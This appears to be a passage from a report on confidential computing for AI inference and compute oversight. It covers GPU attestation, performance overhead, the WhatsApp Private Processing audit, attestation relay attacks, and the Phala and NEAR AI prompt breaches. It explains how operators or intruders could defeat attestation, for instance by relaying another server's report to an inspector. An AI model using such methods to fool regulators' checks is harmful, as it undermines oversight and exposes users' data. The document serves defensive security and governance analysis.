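Hopper was the first GPU family to support a TEE, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). At first, each confidential virtual machine could have only one GPU. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. Attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches, but NVIDIA left the links between them unencrypted to improve performance. Someone who tapped those links could read the traffic, which includes intermediate results calculated from users' prompts.

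Blackwell GPUs have dedicated hardware for encrypting NVLink connections, but software support came later. NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 still listed a temporary limit of one B200 per virtual machine. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user later confirmed that eight B200s were working together over encrypted links. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers now list the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use, and a later release adds the B300.

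This explains why some papers from 2026 describe multi-GPU work as unsupported. In a paper presented at a 2026 conference, Gu and colleagues wrote that their server didn't support it, but they were describing their own test machine. An appendix to the paper discusses Protected PCIe and the encryption planned for Blackwell.

NVIDIA also designed Blackwell to work without bounce buffers. Under a scheme called TDISP, the virtual machine attests the GPU and then gives it direct access to protected memory, while hardware encrypts the connection. The processor, the GPU and their software must all support TDISP. Asad and Grunseid reported that this support was not yet available for their B200 server as of June 2026.

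Support for confidential computing is less clear for racks that combine Blackwell GPUs with Grace, NVIDIA's earlier processor. A reply in *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* explains that NVIDIA fixed Grace's design before Arm, whose technology it uses, completed its confidential computing standard. But a reply in *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* says that the lack of support is specific to a small desktop chip. The release notes for confidential containers list only AMD and Intel processors, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a Grace Blackwell rack can provide the processor's half of the evidence.

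The Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protection to an entire rack. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among its GPUs and processors. The system has since entered production, and Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and IBM Cloud among the cloud providers adopting NVIDIA Confidential Computing. The security and performance studies discussed here used Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, so their findings may not apply to the NVL72.

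### What the protection costs

Confidential mode hardly affects the speed of calculations inside the GPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential AI, the company behind C8s, ran each test on the same server with the mode on and off. Almost all the extra time came from moving data and instructions.

Each instruction that starts a piece of work on the GPU, known as a launch, took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.45. A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token can require many launches. In a test with Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, answering eight requests at once, each step had about 185:

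185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds

The measured time per step rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79, so launches explain nearly all of the increase. Throughput fell by a third. The extra time per step would stay about the same with more requests, so a busy server could spread it over more users. Software can also record a series of launches and submit them together. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per step, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

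Copying results back can also leave the GPU idle. Inference software normally sends each finished token to the main processor while the GPU starts on the next one. In confidential mode, the standard version of one popular program waited for each copy to finish and lost more than a third of its throughput. Asad and Grunseid used patches that move the copying to a separate thread so the GPU can keep working.

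When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them slows it further. Encryption reduced the speed of these links by 10% to 18% and increased the delay for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. If each layer of the model is split across GPUs, they have to exchange results at every layer. Most of the slowdown occurs while the model processes the prompt, because all of the prompt's tokens are processed together and the GPUs exchange a lot of data. Longer answers spread this added time over more tokens.

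NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a separate test on its newer B300. The main results are:

| Source | Hardware | Model | Requests at once | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 | 34% to 39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched software | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 | Less than 1% |
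| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 14% lower throughput with short answers, about 3% with long ones |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched software | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 | 1.5% lower throughput with long answers |
| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched software | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 to 256 | 1.0% to 7.5% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training | A 41-billion-parameter model | Not applicable | Steps take 13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

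Both sources have a commercial interest in low figures, and their headline numbers are somewhat generous. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but more than half of its results were worse than that. Asad and Grunseid say that patches reduce single-GPU overhead from over 34% to under 1%, but the two figures come from different models. The model tested with the patches was about nine times larger, so each step took longer and a fixed delay made up a smaller share of it. Its overhead also reached 6.5% when they varied the lengths of the prompts and answers. Even so, in one single-GPU test the patches reduced the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode. The OpenPcc prototype's median slowdown on an H100 was in the same range.

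Encryption can make loading a model much slower. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, it cut the speed of copying data to the GPU from 51.6 to 3.5 gigabytes per second. At those rates, 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 29 seconds to load instead of two. Another test in the same paper reached about 10 gigabytes per second. The delay matters little for a service that keeps one model loaded all day, but it would be noticeable in one that often switches models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which switching took longer in confidential mode.

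These results don't show how much confidential mode would slow the largest training runs, which use thousands of GPUs in many servers. Network cards in such clusters normally exchange data directly with GPU memory. Confidential mode blocks this on Hopper and Blackwell, so the data have to pass through the main processors of the sending and receiving servers. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the resulting slowdown. Anyone drafting an international agreement that required confidential mode for large training runs would need that figure.

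### Security findings and reliance on NVIDIA

Gu and colleagues also tested what a hostile host could learn or change while an H100 was working. The GPU and driver encrypted most of the data they exchanged, but left some of the accompanying information unprotected. The host could see when the driver sent certain commands and might be able to repeat or omit some of them, although it couldn't read their contents. It could also estimate the size of some transfers from how long they took. The GPU's signal to the driver that it had finished erasing memory was also unprotected, so a host might be able to fake it.

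The researchers didn't report extracting any weights or prompts. They disclosed their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting more of the accompanying information and making the timing less revealing. However, they couldn't fully check the path that matters most for AI, which programs use to send their weights, data and instructions to the GPU. It runs through NVIDIA's CUDA software, parts of which are closed, and the paper lists the path's protection as unknown.

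Researchers tried to read every control register that a host can address. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned nonzero values. NVIDIA hasn't published what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is harmless.

A verifier relies on NVIDIA for almost every part of the GPU's evidence. NVIDIA certifies the key in each GPU, signs the firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the service that lists revoked certificates. NVIDIA also offers to check the whole report. A verifier can instead run NVIDIA's checking software itself, but the software still gets the reference measurements and the revocation list from NVIDIA. If NVIDIA signed harmful firmware and published its measurements as acceptable, the firmware would pass every check. As with Apple's certificates, a government could try to force the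 company to do this.

Adding Intel's or AMD's report doesn't remove this reliance, because the weights and prompts pass through both chips in plaintext and compromising either one could expose them. Apple's two-vendor rule for its Google servers is stricter, because it applies to each component separately.

### What a monitor can conclude

If the reports from both chips are valid, a regulator can conclude that the virtual machine started with known software and was using genuine GPUs with known firmware in a stated mode. The mode matters because NVIDIA's GPUs also have a development mode, which uses the same encryption but lets programmers read performance data. A GPU in development mode fails attestation.

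The regulator has to obtain the attestation reports itself, because a GPU can work without anyone having checked it. According to NVIDIA's release notes, users can mark a GPU as ready by hand. NVIDIA also offers one version of Confidential Computing for AI labs that run their own dedicated servers. It protects the lab from the owner of the building, but it wouldn't help a regulator investigating the lab, because it is designed on the assumption that the lab's host software and administrators can be trusted.

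The reports also cover only the GPUs that produced them. NVIDIA requires every GPU in a server to be in confidential mode, but the GPUs in the next server may not be. The reports don't show where the GPUs are, either.

The GPU's report also does not show what the GPU is working on. Training and inference can use the same driver and firmware, so the GPUs in the licensed server A and the unknown server B from the earlier example could produce matching measurements. The inspector would still depend on the virtual machine's measurement.

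The report doesn't include the amount of computation either. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, which regulators might adapt. But NVIDIA built these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of three proposed designs against an operator who wants to cheat. NVIDIA's GPUs also disable their performance counters in full confidential mode, because the counters could reveal what a user's program is doing, so this possible source of totals is unavailable in that mode.

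The approved software would have to count the operations instead. In Asad and Grunseid's training test, each GPU performed about 550 trillion operations per second. At that rate, a server with eight GPUs would need about 72 years to reach 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. If the work divided perfectly, 1,000 such servers would need 26 days. The regulator would need approved software on all 1,000 servers to log the operations and identify which training run they belonged to.

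## The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

Private Processing is Meta's system for running AI features, such as message summaries and writing help, on WhatsApp messages. WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta normally can't read them. But an AI model too large for a phone has to run on a server, and the phone has to send it the readable text. Meta promises that it can't read the messages there either, because the models run in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs in confidential mode.

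Two outside audits tested that promise before the launch, and in 2026 academic researchers disclosed a further weakness in how phones connect to the service. Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses*, reports that in September Meta began extending Private Processing to its AI glasses, for tasks such as live transcription and recalling past conversations. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, question whether TEEs on a company's servers solve the problem.

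When a user asks for a summary, the WhatsApp app sends the request with an anonymous credential through an outside relay, as in Apple's service. Fastly runs the relay, and Meta's gateway passes the request to a confidential virtual machine called the Orchestrator. Before the app sends any messages, it checks the Orchestrator's attestation and a Cloudflare signature confirming that the measurement is in a public log. The Orchestrator then does similar checks on two more virtual machines, one that runs the language model and one that checks the quality of its answer. The summary returns by the same route.

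### What the auditors examined

Meta hired Trail of Bits, the security company that had commented on Apple's design, to audit Private Processing. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the audit. Six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code, documentation and running servers. They treated Meta's employees as possible attackers, including those with physical access to the machines.

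The consultants didn't attempt physical attacks or review Fastly's relay, Cloudflare's monitoring of the log, or AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware. The audit also left out the possibility that Fastly or Cloudflare might collude with Meta. The auditors found no sign that Meta could obtain users' data during processing or kept it afterwards. They did report 28 findings, and in April and May they checked Meta's fixes:

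| State after the fix review | High severity | Medium | Low | Informational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Not fixed | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| All findings | 8 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 |

NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers a second audit of the summary service, which began at about the same time. It listed another 21 findings, according to heise online's *Writing Help*.

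### Inputs that the measurement left out

Two of the high-severity faults had the same cause. After the hardware had measured a virtual machine, the virtual machine loaded a disk of settings from the host without checking them properly. Some of these settings could change how programs started, so someone who controlled the host could have used them to run unreviewed code inside the enclave. The attestation would still have shown the approved measurement. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of these settings and limits their values to a few kinds of harmless characters.

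The host also supplies tables that describe the virtual machine's hardware, and the operating system acts on them as it starts. The measurement didn't include these tables either, so the host could have used false tables to access memory that SEV-SNP was supposed to protect. Meta replaced the bootloader with one that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the measurement now includes that hash.

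Even if a measurement is correct, the verifier can't use it to detect changes to an input that the designers left out. In the three-digit toy example, the approved software had the measurement 639. Suppose the machine then loads a settings file with the hash 150. If it records the file, the register changes to 764, while an altered file with the hash 208 would change it to 822. If the machine doesn't record the file, the register stays at 639 in both cases, and the verifier can't tell which file was loaded.

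Measuring every input would be impractical. Servers need different addresses and certificates, so each server would have its own measurement and the verifier would need a separate entry for it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, a post from April 2026, therefore gives developers the choice of either measuring an input or treating it as potentially hostile and checking it before use. Meta measured the hardware tables and checked the settings before use.

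One low-severity finding that Meta hadn't fixed was a subtle omission from its logs. Meta logs hashes of its model weights and prompts, which only reviewers bound by confidentiality agreements can read. These hashes cover the files' contents but not their names, so two folders can have the same hash even though the software would use their files differently. Meta replied that these files can't add unmeasured code to the virtual machine and that its code reviews and access controls reduce the risk. A regulator who had approved a particular safety prompt would also want to know that the software was using it for the intended purpose.

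### Patch levels and old reports

The WhatsApp app required a minimum version of AMD's firmware, but it relied on a version number that the firmware itself supplied in the attestation report. An attacker who compromised firmware with a known flaw could have made it report an up-to-date version. AMD also puts the version in the certificate for the key that signs the report, where the firmware can't change it. The app now checks that the two versions match.

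Reports also lacked proof of freshness, because Private Processing left out the random number that a verifier normally sends. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have kept its report and connection key and used them to impersonate the service from any computer for as long as phones accepted them. Meta now includes a random number from each connection in the report.

The public log had a similar weakness, which the auditors rated as informational. Cloudflare's signatures didn't expire, so a server could have kept running an old version after researchers found a flaw in it. Signatures for virtual machines now expire after three weeks.

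The other four high-severity findings concerned the evidence around the measurement:

| Fault | What it undermined | State after the fix review |
|---|---|---|
| The app accepted any genuine AMD chip, whoever owned it | Keys extracted from other AMD chips are available online and could have signed false reports | Partly fixed. Meta logs the certificates of its chips, but this doesn't prove where a chip came from or that nobody has tampered with it |
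| Nothing checked the GPUs' attestation reports | The system had no proof that the GPUs were genuine and in confidential mode | Fixed. The virtual machine checks them before the service starts |
| The app didn't check which of Cloudflare's logs listed a version | A version could have appeared only in a test log that nobody monitored | Fixed. The app accepts only trusted logs |
| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the software from source | One engineer might have hidden a change that reviewers were unlikely to find | Partly fixed. Meta automated its builds and uses more open-source code, but the full images still aren't reproducible |

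Three of the medium-severity findings could have let insiders link anonymous requests to particular users, which would have defeated the purpose of the relay. Meta fixed all three, partly by having phones get their encryption keys from Fastly so that Meta can't give one user a different key.

### What the audit is evidence of

Trail of Bits concludes that the faults lay in how Meta built and deployed the system, not in the idea of a TEE, and that other companies are likely to make the same mistakes. Trail of Bits sells such reviews and advises developers to commission them early, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But its report also describes what Meta left unfixed, and the details support its argument. In several of the worst cases, the attestation would have passed every check, so a user or regulator who looked only at the attestation reports would not have noticed the problem.

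People with the source code and access to the servers found these faults in four weeks, and Meta fixed most of them before launch. That is good evidence for outside review when reviewers get this much access. Trail of Bits adds that Meta could have caught many of the faults by testing what happens when a component misbehaves. For example, the main service would start even if a program that checked the model files reported a failure.

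The audit covers a system that was still under development in early 2025. Its findings don't extend to later versions or to the storage that the glasses need, and Hess and colleagues recommended further reviews as the system matured.

### Seven ways to bind a report to a connection

The later research examined a step that the audit had only partly covered. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web connections, confirms a server's name but not what software it runs. Private Processing and similar services therefore send an attestation report during the TLS handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. The client then has to check that the machine in the report is the one at the other end of the connection.

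If it can't, an operator could relay the report. Suppose an inspector wants to connect to the licensed server A from the earlier example, but the operator routes the connection to the unknown server B. Server B obtains a fresh report from server A and passes it to the inspector. The inspector sees the approved measurement, 639, and starts sending encrypted data that server B can read. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which the auditors cited on freshness, had already warned about relays.

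A random number alone doesn't prevent this, because server B can forward it to server A. Putting the enclave's public key in the report helps only while nobody else has the matching private key. The official record of the vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, describes relays that use a temporary key extracted from the enclave. Poor random numbers could also make such a key predictable.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, say that an official at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the TLS standard, had asked for an exhaustive study of attestation during the handshake. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led the work. The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for possible attacks. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake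 (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the seven methods they tested:

| Method | What ties the report to the connection |
|---|---|
| 1 | The client's random number from the TLS handshake |
| 2 | A separate random number for the attestation |
| 3 | A value that both sides calculate early in the handshake |
| 4 | The server's public key |
| 5 | Methods 2 and 3 together |
| 6 | Methods 2 and 4 together |
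| 7 | Methods 2, 3 and 4 together |

None of them prevented relays. Random numbers and public keys aren't secret, so server B can copy them. The keys that will encrypt the user's data would be a better choice, but they don't exist until the server has finished its part of the handshake, so a report sent earlier can't be bound to them. The researchers therefore suspect that attestation during the handshake can't, on its own, fully bind a report to the connection.

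*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), a companion study, deals with diversion, in which the client's connection goes to a server other than the intended one. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes proving which organisation owns the machine, which would also address the audit's finding about chips that Meta doesn't own. According to the paper, this would stop relays too if the organisation is trustworthy and can rule out physical attacks, but a regulator inspecting that organisation can't assume either condition.

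### Vendor responses and the search for a repair

The researchers first told a vendor about the problem in October 2025. CVE-2026-33697 followed in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The timeline that Sardar and colleagues published in September shows very different responses:

| Product | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' data | Published a warning in March and two more, about related flaws, in August |
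| Prototype adopted by a Confidential Computing Consortium group | Declared vulnerable and archived in July |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Published a warning in July, but still vulnerable according to the researchers |
| Privasys's connection software | Published warnings in September and moved attestation to after the handshake |
| Meta's Private Processing | No response listed, and still vulnerable according to the researchers |

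Meta appears to have changed its design. An earlier version of the researchers' draft on the IETF's website listed Private Processing under method 1, which uses the kind of random number Meta added after the audit. The September version lists Meta's updated specification under method 6, which also failed. The auditors correctly marked the freshness fault as fixed, since an old report no longer works. They had also recommended binding the report to a value calculated from the whole handshake, but Meta's fix didn't do this. Sardar and colleagues note that commercial security reviews often don't include formal analysis and can miss faults of this kind.

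*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a post by Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, objects to headlines saying that the technology's core had broken. It argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or attestation itself. This description is fair, and it means that companies can fix the problem in software. Until they do, the intended machine's hardware can't protect users whose messages go to a different machine.

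The proposed repair is to attest after the handshake, when the two sides share secret keys and the report can include a value calculated from them. Server B would share one set of keys with the inspector and another with server A, so server A's report would contain the wrong value and the inspector would reject it.

The IETF has set up a working group to standardise attested connections. Its charter rules out changes to TLS itself and calls for a design that allows fresh evidence for each connection, with formal analysis alongside the drafting. An older proposal for attestation during the handshake was withdrawn in July 2026, leaving two rival drafts. *Application Layer Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) places attestation after the handshake, while *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (Sheffer, 2026) keeps it during the handshake and adds a second round afterwards. Sardar and colleagues accept that the second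 round may stop relays, but say the first round then adds needless complexity.

Sardar criticizes one draft and is the lead author of the other, though ESORICS, a computer security conference, accepted the research behind the criticism after peer review. Neither draft is yet a standard, and Sardar said in a talk also titled *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* that the proposed repair was still undergoing formal analysis.

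## The November 2026 breaches at Phala and NEAR AI

Trail of Bits found WhatsApp's flaws before the service launched, but Phala and NEAR AI, two smaller companies that sell private inference, learned of theirs after intruders had broken in. At both companies, an intruder could have read prompts that a TEE should have protected, even though the hardware worked as designed.

The breaches test the rule that only approved programs should run inside a TEE. Phala wasn't following the rule, because it had a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. NEAR AI was running the software it said it was running, but a flaw in that software let an outsider run code inside the TEE.

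### Two million prompts with planted secrets

The Phala breach came to light through a study in which the cybersecurity company Dragos tested inference providers, which run AI models for other companies. Customers often reach these providers through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of many providers. Some providers promise zero data retention, meaning they don't routinely store prompts or answers after processing a request.

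Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a unique web link and fake login keys for an empty cloud account. If someone used a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three providers, in one case since mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attacker copied every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the provider rejected before a model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos believes the attacker almost certainly copied real customers'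 requests too.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Some sellers on an AI marketplace offered the lowest prices and logged whatever customers sent them. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives two further examples. MiniMax acknowledged that its security system had saved links from prompts and later opened them, and Notion disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract forbidding it.

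OpenRouter responded on 22 November. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that it dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-data-retention list, some of them only as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for one model. Providers must pass a validation before an endpoint can return to the list. OpenRouter also plans to run similar tests regularly and to check whether providers forward requests to anyone else. It said the study found no breach of OpenRouter's own systems.

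By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers. Andrew Miller, one of several volunteers who review private inference services, writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that the three were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

A regulator could plant secrets in this way without any access to a provider's machines, but the method detects only people who use the secrets they find. A provider that stored every prompt and never used the keys would pass the test. Attestation should be able to fill this gap, because it can show that the provider runs software that doesn't store prompts.

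### Phala's server in developer mode

Phala offers only TEE-based inference and uses attestation as evidence that it keeps its zero-retention promise. The rule against keeping prompts is in public source code, and the attestation should show that this code is running.

According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller argues that the TEE would have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

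Developer modes let programmers see what a program is doing so they can fix it. NVIDIA's GPUs also have one, and a GPU in that mode fails attestation. This protects data only if someone checks the attestation report and refuses to send data when the check fails. Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, a gateway. Users who send prompts through a gateway don't connect to the enclave directly, so someone further along the route has to check the report.

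Phala had received warnings. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had reported similar cases in which customers' traffic passed through software in a developer bypass mode. In August, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) described a gateway that Phala ran for Venice, a company that resells private inference. The gateway used a development version of dstack, an open-source framework for running programs in TEEs. It also built its own code each time it started, instead of running a fixed program that the hardware had measured. A verifier could therefore confirm that the machine had started correctly without knowing exactly which code would handle the prompts. The gateway wasn't necessarily the server the attacker breached in November.

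Phala had a separate breach in June. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) states that an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud service to change other customers' confidential virtual machines. The attacker added a script that ran at startup and may have read passwords and other secrets after the machines decrypted them, according to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026). Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and advised the affected customers to replace their machines and secrets. Users have to trust the system that controls who may change a program, even when that system runs outside the enclave.

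Phala quickly lost most of its business because of the November breach. OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day and sent nothing after 11 November. A gateway like OpenRouter can enforce its rules by cutting off traffic to a provider that depends on it for customers, but this doesn't work against a company that uses its own models internally.

TEE-based providers carry at most 0.5% of the tokens that pass through OpenRouter, yet one of the three companies OpenRouter dropped was apparently Phala. Miller finds this troubling but notes that the sample is small. One company isn't enough to tell whether providers that use TEEs leak more or less than others.

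### NEAR AI's vulnerable inference software

NEAR AI's breach involved SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Between 6 and 8 November an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server, and from there reached other parts of the company's infrastructure. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, lists what was exposed:

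| Data | What the intruder could see or take |
|---|---|
| Requests on the breached server | Could have read them on 8 November, including requests in confidential mode |
| Accounts for Private Chat, a discontinued product | Downloaded details of about 100 users, including names and email addresses |
| 18 AI agents on an older system without a TEE | Retrieved chat histories, settings and logs |
| Access keys of two cloud customers | Exposed in logs |
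| Stored Private Chat conversations and files | No sign of access |

NEAR AI cancelled all active sessions and administrators' credentials, took Private Chat offline, fixed the flaw on every inference server and reported it to the SGLang project. It also replaced the remaining credentials, revoked the two customers' keys and contacted the people whose data it knew the intruder had accessed.

The intruder needed two faults. NEAR AI's settings had left an administrative function in SGLang without a password, and a bug in NEAR AI's proxy, the program that receives requests for the model, let outsiders reach it. Earlier in 2026, the cloud security company Orca Security had found other serious flaws in SGLang, two of which also let outsiders run code without a password if a company had exposed certain features to the network. There is no evidence that the intruder used those flaws, but they show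 that SGLang already needed careful review.

The confirmed thefts were all from systems other than the inference server. A TEE doesn't restrict where the program inside can connect, so once the intruder controlled that program, they could reach everything the server had access to from inside the enclave.

### Correct reports about unsafe software

Taking over a running program doesn't change its launch measurement, so a new report from NEAR AI's server would still have correctly shown that the approved software had started on that machine. But an inspector would have been wrong to conclude that only the approved software was handling prompts.

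NEAR AI likewise explains that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside the TEE. This limit also applies to AI agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a paper on standards for identifying them, notes that a TEE will run whatever code it receives and can't show whether an agent's intentions are legitimate.

The two companies needed different remedies. At Phala, a strict rule against development software could have kept customers' prompts off the server. The same rule would not have stopped the vulnerable program from running at NEAR AI, because the fault was in the version that a verifier would have approved. Someone had to find the fault and then remove that version from the list of approved versions.

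### What volunteer reviewers found and missed

NEAR AI publishes the code and settings of its confidential inference service, so outsiders could look for such faults. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, has reviewed every version of the service's software since July. Miller reports that in August its reviewers noted that SGLang's administrative functions didn't require a password. In September they noted that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outsiders from reaching those functions. But, as teemoon later acknowledged, they didn't notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a bug.

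Reviewers also took months to notice a weakness in Venice's encrypted chat. The enclave encrypts each answer with a key that should belong to the user, but the key reaches the enclave through Venice's server, without protection. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke into that server, could substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November. Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March and missed it, including one review by Miller and two by Bednar. Attestation wouldn't reveal a substitution, because the enclave would be running the approved code and using the key it had received.

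Miller knows of no professional audit of the software behind these services, apart from a 2025 audit of dstack by the company zkSecurity. He also knows of no private inference provider whose bug bounty covers this software. Apple and Meta, by contrast, pay outsiders to look for faults in their services.

Public code clearly helped, since volunteers found part of the problem at NEAR AI three months before the attack, but nobody had to act on it. If a regulator held the approval list, it could refuse to approve a version until the company had set a password, even if no one yet knew how an attacker might exploit the missing password.

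### Nine kinds of failure in six systems

Phala and NEAR AI are not isolated examples of the gap between identity and behaviour. Kang's group audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. Kang describes three of them, in which a system could pass verification even though:

- the model was not the one the user had approved
- nobody had checked the generation settings, which control how the model writes its answers
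- there was no evidence that the processor and the GPU had worked on the same request

The wrong model could pass if, for example, the measurement covered the inference software but not the weights it loaded afterwards. A provider could then charge for a large model and run a cheaper one. The problem would be more serious for a regulator, whose safety tests would be worthless if the company gave users a different model from the one tested.

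Changing generation settings, such as how much randomness the model uses and how long its answers can be, could similarly change how often it gives a harmful answer. NVIDIA's design tries to prevent the third failure by having the virtual machine check the GPU before sharing keys with it.

Kang adds that a program could run the right model, return the right answer, and still copy the prompt to a log on the host. The user would see nothing wrong, and the attestation would still match.

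### Attaching an audit to the measurement

One response is to audit the code inside a TEE. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated audits there and having the TEE sign a certificate that source code with a particular hash passed them. A second certificate, from a build that also ran inside a TEE, shows that the same source code produced the program now running. A verifier with both certificates can conclude that the running program came from code that passed the audits, without seeing the code or the program. This could help companies that refuse to publish their inference software because it contains trade secrets.

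Imamura's prototype runs an open-source security scanner on Python code inside an Intel SGX enclave. The certificate would be only as informative as the audits it is based on. For example, NEAR AI had configured SGLang without a password, so an audit of SGLang's source code alone would not have found the problem.

### Proving what a program can do

Reviews and tests can miss cases that nobody thought to examine. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property in every case the proof's model of the program covers. In December 2026 Kang's group presented Confine, which applies this method to inference software in two designs. Verity is a service that the group built to be easy to verify. Bastion, developed with the company Intrinsic Technologies, proves a narrower property of an existing program.

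| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A new service designed for verification | llama2.c, a compact existing program, without changes |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout |
| Proves that the model's calculations are correct | Yes | No |
| Main privacy result | A successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requesting user's encrypted channel | The program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private channel |

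Verity's privacy proof rules out one kind of leak between users. It shows that data left in memory from an earlier request can't affect a successful answer. A language model stores intermediate results in memory while it writes an answer, and a service may reuse that memory for the next request. Suppose Alice asks about her medical record and Bob's request then uses the same memory. If the program read Alice's leftover data by mistake, that data could affect Bob's answer. A check for invalid memory access wouldn't catch the mistake, because the program has permission to read that memory.

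Bastion works on software that wasn't designed for verification, but it doesn't prove that the answer is right. The proof covers the compiled program, so users don't have to trust that the compiler translated the source code correctly. It also holds for any weights in the supported layout, so a provider could retrain the model without a new proof.

Both designs still depend on the TEE's protection and on the user's software, which has to check that the measurement belongs to the version Kang's group verified. The mathematical model also has to match how the real machine behaves. With Bastion, another program receives the output from the private channel, and a proof about llama2.c doesn't cover what that program does with it.

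A proof like Bastion's for SGLang might have stopped the intruder at NEAR AI from reading prompts, because it would cover hostile requests as well as ordinary ones. It wouldn't have helped at Phala if the server had still been in developer mode, since the proof assumes the TEE's protection is on.

The verified models are tiny by current standards. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3-0.6B takes up about 1.2 gigabytes and Llama-2-7B about 14. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop on verifying AI. Even a two-terabyte model would be about 140 times the size of Llama-2-7B and 1,700 times the size of Qwen3-0.6B.

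The complexity of production software may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the weights, since Bastion's proof doesn't depend on the weights' values. Production software is much more complicated than llama2.c. It handles many users' requests at once, splits models across several GPUs and, on NVIDIA hardware, relies on code that NVIDIA hasn't published. It also changes often. Teemoon had dozens of versions of NEAR AI's software to review in about five months, and any change to the verified code could require the developers to update the proof.

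## Safety monitoring inside private inference at OpenAI and Anthropic

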